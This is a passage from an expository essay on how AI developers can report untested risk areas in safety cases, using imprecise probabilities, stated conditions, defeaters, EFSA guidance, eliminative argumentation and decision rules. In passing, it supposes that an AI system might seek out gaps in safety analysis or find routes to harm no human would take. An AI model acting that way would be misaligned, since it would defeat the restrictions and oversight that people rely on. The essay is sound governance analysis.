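| 0.80 to 0.99 | 0.976 to 0.999 | 0.998 to over 0.999 | Over 0.999 |

(The table assumes separate tests whose errors are independent.) Philosophers call this problem belief inertia. The developer could spend a year building a test that the model then passes, and still have to report a range from 0 to 0.970 for S. A failure would prove the model unsafe, since a safe model never fails this test, but no number of passes could prove it safe.

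This did not trouble Walley, who regarded vacuous ranges as trivial models that nobody should expect to be useful in practice. He pointed out that ranges close to vacuous can lead to reasonable conclusions. The table supports his point, since someone who starts with the nearly vacuous range of 0.01 to 0.99 has a lower probability of 0.990 after four passes.

If belief should reflect only the evidence, and there is no evidence about D, then nothing justifies leaving out the values below 0.01. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, raises this problem for people who adopt ranges in order to reflect only the evidence, since they want the credal set to include every function compatible with it. The introduction to *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* sets out the charge that people who escape inertia seem to do so only by letting something other than evidence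 shape their beliefs. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that inertia isn't an issue for a large class of imprecise beliefs.

Another proposal changes how people learn from results. After each one, they would drop any function that had given it a very low probability. A function that put the probability that the model was dangerous close to 1 gave four passes a probability of about 0.10⁴, or one in 10,000, so they would drop it. Nobody has fully worked out this rule, and someone would have to choose the cutoff.

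Inertia is a serious problem for a theory of complete ignorance, but it is a minor one for a known gap because the developer's experts know something about D. With their range of 0.80 to 0.99 for D, a single pass would move S from 0.776–0.961 to 0.947–0.969, entirely above the bar. A developer may still want to publish the vacuous range to show what follows from assuming nothing about D, but it shouldn't use that range as its starting point when a test becomes available.

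### White's coin

New evidence can also widen a range, which mathematicians call dilation. Roger White's coin puzzle is the standard example among philosophers. You have no idea whether some claim, q, is true, but a friend knows. She paints over a fair coin so that you can't tell which side is heads, then writes "q" on one side and "not q" on the other, putting the true one on the heads side. She tosses the coin, and it lands with "q" facing up. How confident should you be that it landed heads?

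Before the toss, the answer was clearly 0.5. Now consider a function in your credal set that gives q a probability of x:

- If q is true, "q" is on the heads side, so "q" faces up only if the coin lands heads. The probability that q is true and "q" faces up is x × 0.5.
- If q is false, "q" is on the tails side. The probability that q is false and "q" faces up is (1 − x) × 0.5.
- The total probability that "q" faces up is 0.5, so after seeing it, the probability of heads is (x × 0.5) / 0.5, which is x.

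You know nothing about q, so x can be anything from 0 to 1, and your probability for heads has gone from exactly 0.5 to the vacuous range. If "not q" had landed up, the probability of heads would have been 1 − x, which can also be anything from 0 to 1. So you knew before the toss that you would end up with this range whichever side you saw.

White thinks it is absurd that seeing a mark you can't interpret should make you lose a perfectly good opinion about how a fair coin landed. Losing it also seems to break Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which is roughly that your opinion now should match what you expect your opinion to be later. Topey's *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* argues that combining Joyce's account with this principle can lead to inconsistent beliefs. Defenders of ranges must then find a compelling reason to reject the principle or admit that the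 rational opinions in White's case are precise.

Joyce replies that the mark is relevant. Seeing "q" facing up would be good evidence of heads to someone who thought q very likely, and of tails to someone who thought q very unlikely. You haven't ruled out either opinion, so you don't know what the mark shows. Each function in the set, considered separately, also obeys the Reflection Principle, since the average of x and 1 − x is 0.5. The two possible outcomes leave you with the same range but different credal sets, because a function that gives heads a higher probability after one outcome gives it a lower probability after the other.

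This answers the charge of inconsistency better than it explains why dilation seems odd. I. J. Good proved that free information never has negative expected value for a Bayesian making a decision. Dilation partly undermines this result, because a person might prefer not to look at the coin. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele think that part of the result survives for ranges.

The puzzle also depends on knowing nothing about q. If q is "the model is safe in D", with a range from 0.80 to 0.99, you would give heads 0.80 to 0.99 after seeing "q" and 0.01 to 0.20 after seeing "not q". The range does get wider, but you learn something from the coin in both cases, and your earlier probability of 0.5 lies between the two possible ranges.

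A gap in one area can still spread to another if evidence connects them. Suppose the developer learns that its model is unsafe in A or D or both, perhaps from an investigation of an attack that couldn't establish which ability the attackers had used. Confidence that the model is safe in A was exactly 0.99. It now depends on D:

- If confidence in D was 0.99, both areas were equally suspect, and confidence in A falls to 0.50.
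- If confidence in D was 0.80, D is the likelier culprit, and confidence in A falls only to 0.95.

The developer now reports a range of 0.50 to 0.95 for A instead of a single figure. This seems like the right response, because the developer can't tell how much of the problem to attribute to A without knowing more about D. If it assumed 0.95 for D, it would report 0.83 for A, and readers wouldn't know that this figure rested on a guess about a different area.

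### Scoring a range against the outcome

A good scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to be honest. A rule is called strictly proper if a forecaster gets the lowest expected penalty only by reporting the probability she believes. The Brier score is one such rule. Suppose a forecaster thinks a model has a 0.90 chance of passing a test. Her expected Brier penalty is 0.09 if she reports 0.90, but 0.10 if she reports either 1 to sound confident or 0.80 to sound cautious.

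*Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2012), by Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane, extends the Brier score to forecasts with a lower and an upper probability. It also proves that no scoring rule for such ranges can be strictly proper if its scores are real numbers.

A simplified example shows why. The developer's range for D implies that the model would pass the new test with a probability between 0.82 and 0.991. Suppose a rule gives this range a penalty of 0.01 for a pass and 0.70 for a failure. A single forecast of 0.90 has a Brier penalty of 0.01 for a pass and 0.81 for a failure. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.90 then does better on average by reporting the range, because its penalty is the same for a pass and lower for a failure. To prevent this, the rule must give the range a penalty of at least 0.81 for a failure. But then a forecaster whose honest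 opinion is the range can report 0.90 and never receive a larger penalty. If the range is given other penalties, the same problem arises with a different single forecast.

This is a particular problem for Joyce, who holds both that beliefs are rational because of their accuracy and that they should often be imprecise. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler argue in *Scoring imprecise credences* that he can't keep both views, and they offer a weaker requirement that a scoring rule for ranges can meet. Seidenfeld and his colleagues look for a partial solution by specifying how the forecaster makes decisions. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) tries to design suitable scoring rules for settings where the forecaster and the decision-maker can communicate.

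The most important objection for safety cases is that a developer that always gives wide ranges will rarely be proved wrong, and one that always gives 0 to 1 never will be. This applies as much to a gap in one area as to complete ignorance. Reviewers can roughly check a developer's ranges if it has made many forecasts. For example, if it gave a probability of 0.82 to 0.991 for passing each of 40 unrelated tests, and its models later passed only 26 of them (65%), its ranges were almost certainly too optimistic. But this check doesn't reward a developer for making its ranges as narrow as the evidence allows.

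### A distribution over the probability

A Bayesian who wants to show the gap can keep the range from 0.80 to 0.99 and weight each value by its plausibility. For example, the developer might put weight 0.1 on a probability of 0.80 for D, 0.3 on 0.92 and 0.6 on 0.99. The weighted average is 0.95, the same as the experts' single figure. For S, the three values become 0.776, 0.893 and 0.961, with a weighted average of 0.922.

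The developer gives a weight of 0.6 to a value of S that meets the threshold and 0.4 to values that don't, so the decision-maker can see both the spread and where most of the weight lies. When a test became available, the developer could score the weighted average against the result. The distribution would also respond to new evidence without inertia.

But the developer had no evidence to settle on one number for D, and now it has to justify several weights. It is also unclear what the weights represent. A distribution over possible harm rates makes sense because a model's harm rate is a real quantity that nobody knows exactly. In D, however, the model either gives attackers material help or doesn't, so the weights can only describe something like the developer's uncertainty about which expert has judged the evidence correctly. And if the decision-maker uses only the average, she will treat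 this developer exactly like one that reported 0.922 with no gap.

Distributions are more useful for the size of a harm. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure in which one group writes detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes and insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The aim is a probability distribution over outcomes, and the procedure is also meant to uncover events that nobody had imagined. Area D is already on the developer's list, so the developer would gain less from the procedure.

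### A number with a rating beside it

The developer could also keep 0.922 and add a separate rating of the knowledge behind it. Risk researchers Roger Flage and Terje Aven proposed criteria for rating such knowledge as strong, moderate or weak. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) recommends this kind of rating to people who evaluate AI systems. The paper reviewed fairness evaluations of hiring tools and found that only one of 21 common metrics could quantify probabilistic uncertainty.

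The rating describes the available knowledge, not how well the assessors did their work. A careful team with little data should rate its knowledge as weak, even if its assessment is better than that of a team with more data and undisclosed assumptions. This makes it easier for a developer to be honest about D, because a "weak" rating doesn't imply bad work. Wilson and colleagues report some consensus among risk researchers that a probability with such a rating is more informative and trustworthy than one with other kinds of uncertainty judgement. The report card that Wilson and colleagues propose for AI risks still needs testing with its intended users.

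The four methods look like this for the developer that hasn't tested D and the developer that tested all four areas:

| Method | S with D untested | S with all areas tested | What the first report hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single probability | 0.922 | 0.922 | The gap itself |
| Range | 0.776 to 0.961 | 0.922 | Which values the experts find most plausible |
| Distribution | 0.1 on 0.776, 0.3 on 0.893, 0.6 on 0.961 | All weight on 0.922 | How little supports the weights |
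| Probability with a rating | 0.922, weak knowledge of D | 0.922, strong knowledge | How far wrong 0.922 could be |

A rating is easy to understand but can't be used in calculations. The decision-maker learns that 0.922 is unreliable, but not whether the evidence would justify 0.90 or only 0.78. There is also no obvious way to combine "strong" for A, B and C with "weak" for D. Averaging them into "moderate" for the whole case would hide the gap again, so the developer should rate each area separately.

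The width of a probability range doesn't show how strong the evidence behind it is, but a separate rating can. Two experts with excellent but conflicting evidence might produce the same range as two experts with almost none. Wilson and colleagues use both methods. They use ranges for uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge, then ask assessors to rate the knowledge behind those ranges.

Lyon (2017) instead adds a best guess to the range. For D, the developer would report a best guess of 0.95 within a range from 0.80 to 0.99, which gives 0.922 within 0.776 to 0.961 for S. Philosophers haven't settled how to interpret such a pair. Reporting both would still help in a safety case, because others could score the best guess once someone builds a test, and until then readers could see from the range that the test is missing.

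## Explicit conditions and recorded doubts

A best guess inside a range still requires the developer's experts to put figures on area D. If they can't, or if nobody would trust the figures, the developer can leave D out of the calculation and tell readers, either by writing D into the claim as a condition or by recording it in the safety case as an unanswered doubt.

### What a condition leaves open

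The developer might state the condition in its report by writing, "If the model is safe in D, our confidence in S is 0.970." This figure is a conditional probability, the probability of one claim if another is true. Because the areas are independent, the developer can calculate it from the results for A, B and C alone.

A decision-maker still needs to know how probable S is without the supposition. Call the condition K. Either K holds or it doesn't, so the probability of S is an average over the two possibilities:

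P(S) = P(S if K) × P(K) + P(S if not K) × (1 − P(K))

The developer has supplied only P(S if K). A reader who has her own figure for P(K) still doesn't know P(S if not K), except that it lies between 0 and 1. Putting in those two values gives the limits:

- lowest P(S) = P(S if K) × P(K)
- highest P(S) = P(S if K) × P(K) + 1 − P(K)

Take a different safety case, which gives a probability of 0.970 that a model is harmless if the evaluators drew out its full abilities. A reader who gives that condition a probability of 0.80 can place the probability that the model is harmless between 0.776 and 0.976. The upper limit is high because the model may be harmless even if the evaluators did not draw out its full abilities.

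In the four-area example, S can't be true unless the model is safe in D, so P(S if not K) is 0. The upper limit therefore falls to the lower limit, 0.970 × P(D). A reader with no idea about D can again say only that P(S) is between 0 and 0.970.

Stating a condition lets someone else supply the missing probability. For example, a government agency might have seen unpublished work on long operations by other companies' models. It could multiply 0.970 by its own probability for D without reassessing the rest of the case. If the developer had reported only 0.922, the agency would first have to find out what probability the experts had assumed for D, then divide 0.922 by it.

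The condition needs careful wording, because "If the model is safe in D, then S is true" can also be read as a single statement that is false only if the model is safe in D and dangerous somewhere else. The probability of that statement is 1 − 0.030 × P(D), where P(D) is the probability that the model is safe in D, so it rises as the model becomes less likely to be safe there. It is 0.972 if P(D) is 0.95, and 0.997 if P(D) is 0.10. A developer whose model is probably unsafe in D could therefore truthfully report 0.997 confidence in the if-then statement. The developer should instead report the probability of S given that the model is safe in D.

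### When European food scientists may use a condition

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) advises the European Union on risks in food and animal feed. Its *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) tells scientists to quantify the combined effect of as many uncertainties as they can, using a probability or a range of probabilities, and to describe the rest in words. The quantitative result is then conditional on their assumptions about the uncertainties they left out, and they must state those assumptions beside it. Scientists who state no assumption about an omitted uncertainty have usually assumed that it makes no difference.

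For each item left out of the probability, the report has to explain which part of the assessment it affects, what causes it, why nobody could quantify it, what the scientists assumed and what might reduce it. The report may not describe the item's size. Benford and colleagues rule out words such as "negligible", "minor" and "unlikely", because anyone who can use them has some idea of the size and should include the item in the probability, at least roughly.

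The developer's experts were willing to say that confidence in D lies between 0.80 and 0.99. Under the European guidance, even a range like this quantifies D, so they should report 0.776 to 0.961 for S and drop the condition. They could use the condition only if they were unable to say anything about D. To test this, Benford and colleagues suggest starting with the whole scale from 0 to 100% and striking out every part that isn't credible. Experts who can't strike out any of it should report the answer as inconclusive or unknown.

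*The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, the longer opinion that accompanies the guidance, warns that a conditional conclusion gives no information about how probable its assumptions are or what happens if they are wrong. It therefore advises scientists to consider whether to offer such a conclusion at all. Its example of a conclusion with an openly stated condition is a 2008 statement on melamine, an industrial chemical that had contaminated food. EFSA estimated that people in a high-exposure scenario would take in more than the tolerable daily amount, but said it did not know whether such a scenario might occur in Europe. Officials could at least use that statement to decide what to look for.

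A condition also passes a hard judgement from the assessor to the decision-maker, who can ignore the gap, pay for research or take precautions. Each choice implies some view of how large the gap is, and the opinion acknowledges that the scientists would generally be better placed to form that view. A developer is likewise better placed than its board, which mostly knows only what the developer has told it about the model.

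One reply to this applies more to companies than to EFSA, which makes its experts declare their interests and keeps them out of discussions where they have a conflict. A developer has a commercial interest in a high figure for D, so a reviewer may prefer to get 0.970 from the developer with the condition attached, and the figure for D from somebody else.

An expert who gives a probability for a condition needs to know exactly what the condition means. Benford and colleagues ask for a procedure that would, in principle, settle the question, and tell scientists to check the question word by word for vague terms such as "high" and "safe". "The model is safe in D" fails this check. A better condition would specify the attackers' skill, the kind of network, the time allowed and how much more often they may succeed with the model than without it. Even if nobody can run that test yet, two experts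 who give different probabilities would at least be disagreeing about the same claim.

### Declaring the assumptions behind an evaluation

A safety case usually depends on many more conditions than its authors have written down. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulation should force developers to list them. The two worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley. For a model that already exists, they identify three assumptions:

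- The evaluators have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the proxy tasks can't do the dangerous task either.
- The evaluators drew out the model's abilities adequately.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify all three assumptions for deliberate misuse, although this would be demanding. The evaluators would have to understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. They might also need better access than the public has, for example to a version of the model without safety training. For harm that a model causes on its own initiative, Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify the second or third assumption. A model might find a route to harm that no human would take and that doesn't require the skills tested by the proxy tasks.

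Forecasts about models that don't exist yet need seven assumptions. Three are versions of those above. The others concern precursor capabilities, which are weaker abilities that developers expect to see before the dangerous ones:

- The precursors really are necessary for the dangerous ability.
- The gap between them, measured in computing power, is wide enough for evaluators to notice the precursor in time.
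- The developer tracks everything that makes models more capable.
- Its forecasts from those inputs are accurate.

Barnett and Thiergart think the tracking is feasible, but that nobody can currently justify the assumptions about necessity and the gap rigorously. The two abilities might even appear together if they have a common cause.

Under their proposal, developers would publish the list with a justification for each assumption, unless publication would help attackers. Outside experts would review the list and justifications. If a justification is inadequate, nobody should draw conclusions about the model beyond the specific tests it took. For high-risk systems, development should stop unless the reviewers judge that the assumptions hold with very high probability.

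This standard is stricter than the European one. An EFSA scientist may publish a conclusion that depends on an assumption she can't assess, as long as she says so. Barnett and Thiergart would let the developer in the four-area example claim only that its model passed the tests for A, B and C. They don't give a number for "very high", but the developer's own threshold implies one, since S reaches 0.90 only if D is at least 0.928.

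Their list of assumptions also does not cover D. The developer has considered long operations as a threat, which is enough to satisfy the first assumption as its title is worded. The second assumption concerns the quality of proxy tasks, and D has none. A developer could address both assumptions honestly without mentioning that it had no test for one of the threats it considered. Barnett and Thiergart call the list non-exhaustive, and a regulator who adopted it should add an entry requiring at least one informative result for every threat considered.

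### Restricting use so that the claim no longer covers D

"The model is safe in D" is a condition about the world, true or false whether or not the developer states it. "Nobody can use the model for long operations" is a restriction on use, which the developer can try to make true. If the developer succeeds, the top claim becomes that the model, as offered to customers, gives attackers no material help. Confidence in that claim is 0.970, without the condition about D.

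But the restriction may fail, so it needs a confidence of its own. Let r be the confidence that the restriction would stop attackers if the model were dangerous in D. Attackers get no help in D if the model is safe there, or if it is dangerous and the restriction works:

confidence in the new claim = 0.970 × [P(D) + (1 − P(D)) × r]

| Confidence that the restriction works | Lowest confidence in the new claim, nothing assumed about D | Lowest confidence, D at least 0.80 |
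|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.776 |
| 0.50 | 0.485 | 0.873 |
| 0.90 | 0.873 | 0.951 |
| 0.95 | 0.922 | 0.961 |
| 1 | 0.970 | 0.970 |

A developer that relies on the restriction alone needs confidence of about 0.93 in it to reach the 0.90 bar. If the decision-maker also accepts the experts' lower limit of 0.80 for D, about 0.64 is enough. A restriction too weak to justify a release by itself can therefore be enough when combined with a cautious judgement about the model. The developer can also test a restriction today by paying people to get round it, which is a practical advantage over D.

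The developer can enforce the restriction only if it controls the computers that run the model. If anyone can download the model, or a thief has copied it, no restriction on use will hold. The restricted use must also depend on something the developer can withhold, because terms of service won't stop a criminal. Long operations need long sessions, memory between sessions and tools that let the model act on a network, and the developer could limit or withhold any of these. Even then, an attacker can write software that feeds the model one short task after another and stores the memory on their own machine. A cap on session length would therefore have to come with monitoring that connects sessions from the same user, and a careful attacker would use several accounts.

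The nuclear guidance allows a similar approach, but its restrictions are easier to trust because plant equipment can't seek out gaps in the safety analysis, as an AI system might.

Someone also has to check that the restriction is still in place. Anthropic's classifiers were absent from its contractor platforms for eleven months before anyone at the company noticed. Checking is harder for outsiders. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The paper found many commitments too vague for outsiders to determine whether a company had kept them. The scores cover only the written policies, so a company may enforce its restrictions better than its policy promises, but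 a reviewer can't assume this.

Stelling and colleagues want companies to pair a measure of risk with a measure of control, so that a model that crosses a capability threshold can be released only with safeguards of a stated strength. This can't work for D because the test needed to measure the capability is missing. A developer that relies on a restriction in D therefore has to impose it from the first day of release, without waiting for a warning.

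EFSA faces the same problem with human behaviour. Its scientists sometimes assess a food assuming consumers will follow dietary advice, and the conclusion changes if many don't. Unlike consumers who ignore advice, attackers deliberately try to defeat restrictions, so past compliance by ordinary customers is weak evidence that a restriction will stop attackers.

### Recording the gap as a defeater

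Some safety case writers prefer to state a gap as a reason for doubt, called a defeater. In the four-area example, a defeater could read, "The model may give attackers material help with long operations, and nobody has tested this." It goes in the diagram beside the claim it threatens and stays there until someone addresses it.

Assurance 2.0, a method for writing safety cases, requires authors to look for defeaters as they work, partly to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) want authors to record each defeater and how they resolved it, so that nobody repeats the work and reviewers can see which objections the authors considered.

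The developer can respond to the defeater about D in three ways:

1. **Resolve it.** Someone builds the test and the model takes it. A pass largely answers the doubt. A failure confirms it, and S is false.
2. **Change the claim or the system.** The developer restricts long operations, or claims safety only in A, B and C.
3. **Accept it as a residual doubt.** The defeater stays in the finished case, with the reasons for tolerating it.

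The standard for acceptance comes from the method's general aim of indefeasible confidence, which Bloomfield and Rushby define as confidence that no remaining doubt would change the decision. Authors must identify the doubts but don't have to remove them all. They estimate how likely each doubt is to come true and how bad the consequences would be, then multiply the two to get a risk. They may accept some risks but must reconsider the case if others are too high. In both cases, they make the judgement deliberately and write it down.

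Their example is a system that tolerates two faults. Its designers have good reason to think that no mission will have more than two, but a third is possible. Here the probability can be calculated, because engineers know roughly how often components fail. Suppose, for illustration, that a mission has 0.01 faults on average and that they occur independently. The chance of three or more is then about one in six million. A reviewer can accept that risk unless the consequences are enormous.

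The same calculation can't be done for D because there is no likelihood to start from. *Guidance on quantitative pest risk assessment*, another EFSA document, explains that if scientists can't quantify a source of uncertainty, it could add any amount of further uncertainty in either direction, and it is questionable whether they can draw any conclusion. No one can show that a risk is negligible if it could be anywhere from zero to the full consequences of a successful attack.

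At the lower end of the experts' range for D, 0.80, the chance that the model is dangerous in D is 0.20. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a false safety claim means a yearly probability of disaster of one in a thousand. D then contributes one in 5,000 per year, which is 2,000 times the limit of one in ten million. To meet that limit, the developer would need confidence of at least 0.9999 in D. Its confidence in the areas it tested, A, B and C, is only 0.99, so they would also exceed the limit, by a factor of 100. The figures for those areas differ from the one for D because the developer can defend them with test results and improve them by testing more.

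Bloomfield and Rushby also mention unavoidable residual risks. D does not belong in this category. Although nobody knows how to build the test, the developer can avoid the risk by not releasing the model, or by releasing it without the tools that long operations need.

Another way to shrink the product is to limit the consequences. Bloomfield and Rushby write that when a type of aircraft enters service, regulators need assurance only for the first few planes and months, not for the lifetime of every plane of that type. That experience then supports the next step. A developer could likewise begin with a small group of vetted customers. The comparison is imperfect, because every flight tests the plane, whereas a month without incidents tests D only if some customers attempt long operations. One misused copy of the model could also do as much harm as a thousand.

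The European guidance and Assurance 2.0 have opposite rules for recorded doubts, but both lead to the same conclusion. EFSA scientists may not call an uncertainty negligible if they leave it out of the number, while Assurance 2.0 requires anyone who leaves a defeater in the case to argue that it is small enough to accept. If the developer can argue that the doubt about D is small, it has an estimate for D and should use it in the calculation. Otherwise, it has no grounds for accepting the doubt.

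### The same gap as an assumption

Assurance 2.0 also allows a less demanding option that could undo much of this. Every branch of a finished argument must end in evidence, a separate subcase, a residual doubt or an assumption. The developer could end the branch for D by assuming that the model is safe there. The software would not flag this, because its structural check for a valid argument accepts assumptions. The argument would then be logically valid, meaning that the top claim follows if the premises are true.

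Reviewers also check the argument for soundness, which means asking whether its premises are true. An assumption about D ought to fail this check. Bloomfield and Rushby let authors treat missing parts of an unfinished case as if they were good, but call such parts catastrophic in a final evaluation. Whether a reviewer notices the gap may depend on the wording. "Assumption: the model is safe in D" looks like one more line of the argument, while "Doubt: nobody has tested D" describes the same gap but looks like work still to be done. The second wording suits a developer that carries the burden of proof.

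AI safety cases are likely to be left with more explicit conditions and recorded doubts than aircraft safety cases, because Bloomfield and Rushby's standard requires a near-complete understanding of how a system works.

### Eliminative argumentation

If many doubts remain, a reader will want some measure of progress. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, developed a method for this called eliminative argumentation. It goes back to Francis Bacon's idea that people gain knowledge by ruling out the alternatives. Developers of a safety case list the reasons a claim might be false, rule out as many as they can, and report how many they have eliminated.

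Their defeaters come in three kinds, which area A can illustrate. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, for example that the model can find serious vulnerabilities. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, for example that an evaluator may have recorded the scores wrongly. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence is accurate. For example, the model may have scored badly only because it had poor tools.

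At the level of the four areas, the developer has eliminated three of four rebutting defeaters. The method's notation for this is 3|4, which is a count and doesn't mean 0.75. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, whose work the method draws on, called such a grade a Baconian probability to distinguish it from ordinary probability.

Treating 3|4 as a probability of 0.75 would be wrong in any case. In the example, confidence in S is 0.922 if confidence in D is 0.95, and 0.485 if confidence in D is 0.50, but the count is 3|4 in both cases. Dividing the doubt about A into ten narrower doubts and eliminating them all would change the count to 12|13 without anyone learning anything new. A developer that never thought of D would report 3|3.

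The count is useful for comparing a case with its own earlier version. If the developer's list of doubts stays the same and the count goes from 3|4 to 4|4, the case has improved. If the list grows from four doubts to six and the count goes from 3|4 to 3|6, the case looks worse, but the developer now understands the system better. An ordinary probability would only drop, whereas the count lets a reader see that the developer has found two new doubts and lost no evidence.

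However, a doubt counted as eliminated may still be valid. The developer has crossed A off at 0.99, and the method doesn't record the remaining 0.01. This hardly matters with four doubts, but with a hundred, each crossed off at 0.99 and independent of the others, the count would be 100|100 and the probability that all of them were truly eliminated would be only 0.37.

### Readers who drop the condition

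When people report a claim to the board, they can leave out the condition "If the model is safe in D". A director who hears only "97% confident" will think that S has met the 0.90 threshold, when it might be at 0.776.

In EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, Hart, Maxim and colleagues (2019) tell press officers to state any assumptions that a conclusion depends on, and not to let a headline imply more certainty than the scientists expressed. They admit that research on how to convey uncertainty to non-scientists is limited, and that some of their guidance rests on judgement. They don't show that readers remember a condition after reading it.

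Sometimes the law or a decision-maker demands a plain answer, such as "safe" or "not safe", with no conditions attached. In these cases, Hart and colleagues allow the uncertainties to appear only in the supporting text. A decision to release a model usually requires such an answer. Benford and colleagues have scientists and decision-makers agree beforehand on how much certainty justifies one. In the four-area example, the unconditional confidence in S must therefore reach 0.90. The conditional confidence of 0.970 doesn't count towards that threshold, and a developer that knows nothing about D has to answer "cannot conclude".

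In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose a different remedy, in which decision-makers write a short safety case about their own understanding. It includes a register of what they have not grasped and whether that matters. A director approving the four-area model would have to write that she doesn't know whether it is safe in D, and that S is false if it isn't, which would make it hard for her to then quote 0.970.

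The researchers tried the approach on two scenarios, including one in which a fictional robotics company wanted to use an AI agent to write product code. They played the roles themselves. They also designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding but had not yet given them to anyone. They found that AI developers don't provide safety cases that their customers could build on. A company that puts a developer's model into its own product may therefore never see the condition.

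### Conditions that carry most of the doubt

A developer can make its number as high as it likes by moving more of the case into the condition:

| What the developer assumes | Stated confidence in S |
|---|---|
| The model is safe in D | 0.970 |
| The model is safe in C and D | 0.980 |
| The model is safe in B, C and D | 0.990 |
| The model is safe in A, B, C and D | 1 |

The claim in the last row is circular, since it amounts to saying that the model is safe if it is safe. The first row has some of the same defect, because the developer has measured its confidence in the easy part of the claim and assumed the hard part, D. If the experts' lower limit for D is right, the doubt about D may be as high as 0.20, compared with 0.03 for the other three areas together.

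The European rule blocks the lower rows because the developer has figures for A, B and C and may not turn them into assumptions. It allows the first row only if the developer can say nothing about D. Barnett and Thiergart's demand for a justification would block all four rows. Where neither rule applies, a reviewer can ask how much of the total doubt comes from the condition. If most of it does, or if nobody can tell, the developer should put the condition in the headline and the number in the text.

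### Long lists and unequal doubts

Honest authors may list dozens of conditions in a safety case. If the conditions are in alphabetical order, readers will probably skim them and may overlook an untested area listed among minor caveats about sample sizes and software versions. A long list can therefore protect a developer from blame without informing readers.

Benford and colleagues recommend ranking uncertainties by how large they are and how strongly they affect the result. But they also rule out describing the size of a gap that the number doesn't cover, so the developer can't rank such gaps by size. It can still rank them by consequence, because the structure of the argument shows what would happen if each condition failed. If D fails, S is false. If the tasks for B were unrealistic, S may still be true, and the developer returns to whatever confidence it had in B before testing. The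 developer can therefore separate conditions whose failure would make the claim false from those whose failure would only weaken the evidence, without assigning probabilities. METR made a similar request in 2025, when it asked Anthropic which evidence would change the conclusion.

The problem is worse in eliminative argumentation, because the count of eliminated doubts doesn't show which doubts remain. Suppose one developer has tested everything except long operations, and another has tested everything except the writing of fraudulent emails. Earlier models have written such emails for years, and we assume for this example that this has had little visible effect on victims' losses. Both developers report 3|4, meaning that they have eliminated three of four doubts. Either could also add 96 trivial doubts to its list, quickly eliminate them and report 99|100.

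Defenders of the method can rightly answer that nobody should compare counts from different lists, and that the unresolved doubts matter more than the number resolved. This suggests printing the unresolved doubts in full wherever the count appears, as in "three of four doubts resolved, with long operations untested," so that the count is hard to misread.

Conditions and defeaters make the decision-maker aware of the gap, but to approve the release, she still has to form some view of how likely the model is to be dangerous in D. Bloomfield and Rushby give weighing residual doubts as one of the main uses for probabilities in their method. So a developer that left D out of its stated probability because it had no probability for D will be asked for one when it wants the doubt accepted.

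## Deciding on deployment when the probability is a range

However the developer reports the gap in area D, the decision-maker must eventually approve the release or refuse it. In the four-area example, she approves only if confidence in S is at least 0.90. That bar follows from what she stands to gain and lose. Suppose that deployment gains 1 if S is true and loses 9 if it is false, in whatever unit she likes, and that waiting gains and loses nothing. If p is the probability of S, then:

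expected gain from deployment = p × 1 − (1 − p) × 9 = 10p − 9

The expected gain is zero when p is 0.90. With the single probability of 0.922, the expected gain is 0.22, so she should deploy. The experts' range for D gives a range for p from 0.776 to 0.961, so the expected gain lies between −1.24 and 0.61, which favours waiting at the low end and deployment at the high end.

*Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) discusses a well-known case from intelligence work, the debate over Abbottabad, the Pakistani town where American forces found Osama bin Laden in 2011. The president received a range of probabilities and later admitted that the debate had frustrated him.

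### Rules for choosing with a range

Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares several decision rules that statisticians have proposed for ranges. Under the worst-case rule, which he calls Γ-maximin, the decision-maker finds each option's lowest expected gain across the credal set and picks the option for which it is highest. The lowest expected gain from deployment is −1.24, and the gain from waiting is always 0, so she waits. Under a best-case rule, she would deploy because the highest expected gain from deployment is 0.61.

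Other rules only remove options. Under interval dominance, she drops an option if its highest expected gain is below another option's lowest. Under E-admissibility, she keeps every option that is best according to at least one probability function in the credal set. Deployment is best if S is above 0.90 and waiting is best if it is below, so she keeps both.

| Rule | Deployment compared with waiting | Advice |
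|---|---|---|
| Single probability | 0.22 against 0 | Deploy |
| Worst case | −1.24 against 0 | Wait |
| Best case | 0.61 against 0 | Deploy |
| Interval dominance | −1.24 to 0.61 overlaps 0 | Either |
| E-admissibility | Each is best somewhere in the range | Either |

With more options, one rule can pick an option that another excludes. In Troffaes' example, the probability that a coin lands heads is between 0.28 and 0.70, and someone can choose one of six bets. One bet always pays 2.35. Three of the others pay 4 on heads only, 4 on tails only, or 3 on heads and 2 on tails. The worst-case rule picks the 2.35 bet, because each of the others could have a lower expected gain. E-admissibility excludes it, because at every probability in the range one of those three has a higher expected gain. E-admissibility leaves three of the six bets, and interval dominance leaves five.

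Troffaes doesn't recommend one rule over the others. He notes that as evidence narrows the range, E-admissibility and interval dominance leave fewer options. The worst-case rule usually picks one option even under complete ignorance, which suits someone who only wants the most pessimistic answer.

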